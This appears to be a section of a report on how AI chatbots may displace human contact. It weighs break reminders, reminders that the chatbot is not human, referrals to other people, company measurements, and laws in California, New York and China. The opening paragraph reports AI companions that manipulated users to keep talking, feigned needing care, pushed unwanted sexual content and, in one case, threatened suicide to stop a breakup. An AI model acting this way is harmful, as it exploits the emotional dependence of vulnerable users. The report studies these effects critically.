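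Making users feel obliged to return could do more harm than the lost seconds. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots programmed to seem to need daily visits, and others that unlock new features for people who talk to them more. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, when aged 18 to 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed unwanted sexual content. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

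### Reminders

Reminders to take a break are easy to confuse with reminders that the chatbot is not a person.

Break reminders are familiar from social media. Platformer proposed them for people who spend several hours a day with a chatbot, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions that ChatGPT now shows them during long sessions. It does not report any test of whether users take the breaks or what they do during them.

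A timer may also miss the people it is meant for. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, how often people used chatbots and how their use changed over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. A reminder that appears after three hours would never reach someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a day for a minute each time.

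The second kind of reminder rests on the idea that people become attached because they forget they are talking to software. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, dispute this in an opinion paper published in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people became strongly attached to companions they knew were not human.

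They also give two reasons why reminders could do harm:

- People may confide in a chatbot precisely because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip. A reminder could encourage them to confide more, and confiding strengthens attachment.
- A reminder may distress someone who has nobody else. In Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, Campos-Castillo warns that it could even prompt suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality.

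The first argument is weaker than it looks, because people who already know that a chatbot is not human have already had that encouragement to confide. The second is more worrying and has some basis. UW-Milwaukee mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot. But a single case cannot show that reminders cause such thoughts, and the researchers call for more research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

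Disclosure can change how people feel if they would otherwise think they were talking to a human, as the German experiment with written answers found. Repeated reminders are different, because they tell someone who has paid for a Replika subscription nothing new.

A company could settle much of this by showing reminders to a random half of its adult users and comparing the groups' loneliness, distress and time with other people after a few months. It would need to monitor isolated users closely and stop the trial if they got worse.

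### Prompts that send users to other people

A chatbot can also suggest that the user talk to somebody else. Shi and colleagues want AI systems to periodically encourage people to share a worry with a friend, a relative or a professional.

The closest thing to a trial is the six-week test of Flourish, where loneliness fell very slightly faster among students who had the app. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, talks for a few minutes and then recommends an activity from a range, some of which involve other people, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. The researchers suspect that these real-world activities helped reduce loneliness.

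The trial cannot confirm that, because the app also offered journaling, mindfulness exercises and badges, and the control group had no app. When the researchers asked students about using the app, only 10% mentioned an improvement in their social lives. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. A better test would give everyone the same app but remove the social suggestions for half.

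The student trial reported by UBC Psychology provides stronger evidence that contact with another person helps once it happens. But the researchers arranged the students' conversations. A chatbot that only recommends a conversation leaves the user to arrange it, which is the difficult part, and someone with no friends to call may find the suggestion painful. Naming a particular person or a local group with a regular meeting time would probably help more.

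### What companies have changed and measured

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on emotional reliance, which it defines as signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that 0.15% of them was about 1.2 million people.

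OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT's default model to encourage contact with other people when a user seems too attached, and reported the results in three ways:

| Test | Result for emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| Estimate from recent real conversations | About 80% fewer undesired replies than the GPT-5 of August 2025 |
| Experts' ratings of 507 difficult replies | 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
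| Automated test on difficult conversations | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% for the earlier GPT-5 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test, and experts agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about which replies were desirable. All three measures assess what ChatGPT writes, so they don't show whether anyone became less attached or saw a friend. OpenAI's example of a good reply is addressed to a user who prefers talking to the model over talking to people. It includes a reminder that the model is no replacement for people and a question about what makes talking to it easier. The question is sensible, but it also encourages the user to keep chatting.

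OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. These tests should detect a new model that encourages exclusive attachment, but they would not detect a small average loss of contact across hundreds of millions of people, which is the kind of effect the French trial and the AI break suggest.

Anthropic estimates that users show emotional attachment to Claude in about one in 1,200 interactions and dependency in about one in 2,500, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It looked for both because they make a conversation more likely to undermine a user's own judgement. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and Anthropic does not know why. Anthropic's rates cannot be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies defined and counted attachment differently.

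### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to people in the state to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for human. They must also have safeguards for vulnerable users. The law's rules on regular reminders mainly concern minors.

As signed, SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as software that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT can clearly do more than that, so it may well be covered. Shi and colleagues call the definition "reasonably broad" but want the law to clearly include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

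New York's law extends reminders to adults. Higley reports that companion platforms must remind people, at intervals of no more than three hours, that no human is replying and that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise this kind of notice. Because the law concerns companion platforms, it is also arguable whether it covers an assistant that somebody uses as a companion.

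China's internet regulator came closer to a rule on displacement in December 2025, when it published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would bar providers from designing these services to replace social contact, and would require them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ. The draft defined the services by how they behave, so it could cover a general-purpose assistant with a warm personality.

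A ban on a design goal would cover a company that advertises its chatbot as better than friends. It would be much harder to apply to unintended displacement of human contact. For example, no one designed the assistants in Zhao and colleagues' trial to replace a coworker.

### Should the rules cover general-purpose assistants?

Shi and colleagues argue that rules for companion apps should also cover general-purpose assistants, because people often begin to confide in an assistant they opened for another reason. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI, although nobody had told ChatGPT to act as a companion. Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults also supports wider coverage. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, most of them through general-purpose assistants, while only 5% had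 used an app designed for companionship.

Beyond wider coverage, Shi and colleagues propose that companies should:

- warn new users that the assistant may change whom they turn to for support
- notify users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support
- stop rewarding emotional conversations for the time and return visits they produce
- publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with loneliness and less human contact

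The first argument against the notices is that many people would see them without needing them. Shi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of interactions with assistants involve emotional support. If software detected 90% of those conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, then out of 1,000 conversations it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 49, so nearly two-thirds of the notices would be mistakes. People who see many mistaken notices will probably stop reading them.

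Detection also requires companies to analyse private conversations for signs of emotion, which some users would dislike more than the risk itself. In the United States, courts might also block such rules. Platformer reported that by March 2025 they had cited free speech in blocking most state laws that restrict social media. And if reminders do hurt isolated people, a wider law would hurt more of them.

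A notice about emotional support would also miss much of the problem if Zhao and colleagues are right that ordinary tasks displace human contact. A request for a recipe, for example, would not be flagged as emotional. The evidence therefore supports auditing general-purpose assistants more than adding notices to them. An audit could detect displacement whatever its cause if it included a randomised comparison, but the audits that Shi and colleagues describe would look only for correlations.

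### Options for virtual worlds

The same choices arise for AI characters, but other people may also be in the room. A character could follow a departing visitor to the door or stand in the way, which may be harder to ignore than a chatbot's written description of grabbing the visitor's arm. SB 243 exempts video game bots that can talk only about the game, so it would exempt a shopkeeper that discusses only swords, but probably not a regular in a virtual bar that chats about anything.

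#### Marking AI characters

A platform could display a symbol above every AI character, so that people looking for human company can tell which characters are controlled by people. No published trial seems to have tested this in a shared world. Laboratory experiments suggest that the symbol would matter, because people feel much more social presence when they believe that a person controls a figure. The symbol would also protect human newcomers from being mistaken for bots.

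The mark would have to change whenever control does, because people in the London experiment largely failed to notice the switch.

Labeling a character as AI is less likely to lead to harassment than the "AI-generated" content label that VRChat rejected, because the character has no feelings to hurt. Users might still harass whoever added the character.

#### Limiting their number

A limit on AI characters is also only a proposal. A fixed limit would apply equally to a busy bar, where disguised AI characters could crowd out conversations between people, and to an empty world, where an AI guide could keep a visitor from leaving before someone else arrives. A platform could instead remove AI characters as people join, as some games replace bots with players, and compare how many conversations people have with each other under different limits.

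#### Introducing users to each other

An AI character could tell two strangers that they are both struggling with their first avatar, then leave them to talk. Evidence supports parts of this idea, but it doesn't come from virtual worlds. The Canadian students benefited from random pairing, without matching by interests.

*Remini* (2025) tested a chatbot as a go-between for people who were already close. The chatbot guided pairs through sharing memories, with prompts that responded to what they wrote. These pairs felt closer afterwards and disclosed more to each other than pairs whose chatbot only suggested memories to discuss, though both chatbots improved bonding. Strangers in VRChat have no shared memories to discuss, so an AI character there would need to give them something to do together. Developers should judge the character by how often the two people meet again without it.

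#### Keeping peer help beside AI help

VRChat already does this on its Discord server. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of help may complement each other, but they did not test whether this arrangement preserves more human contact than others.

Chow and colleagues found that AI use discourages people from consulting colleagues more when it is private than when it is visible. This suggests that a bot may work better in the same thread as everyone else than in a separate channel, because members can correct its answers or add "same problem here".

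The bot could also answer only after a question had gone an hour without a reply. Members would then have the first chance to help, and the man with the bent index finger would still have received a reply. To choose the delay, a platform could vary it at random and count how many newcomers later answer someone else's question.
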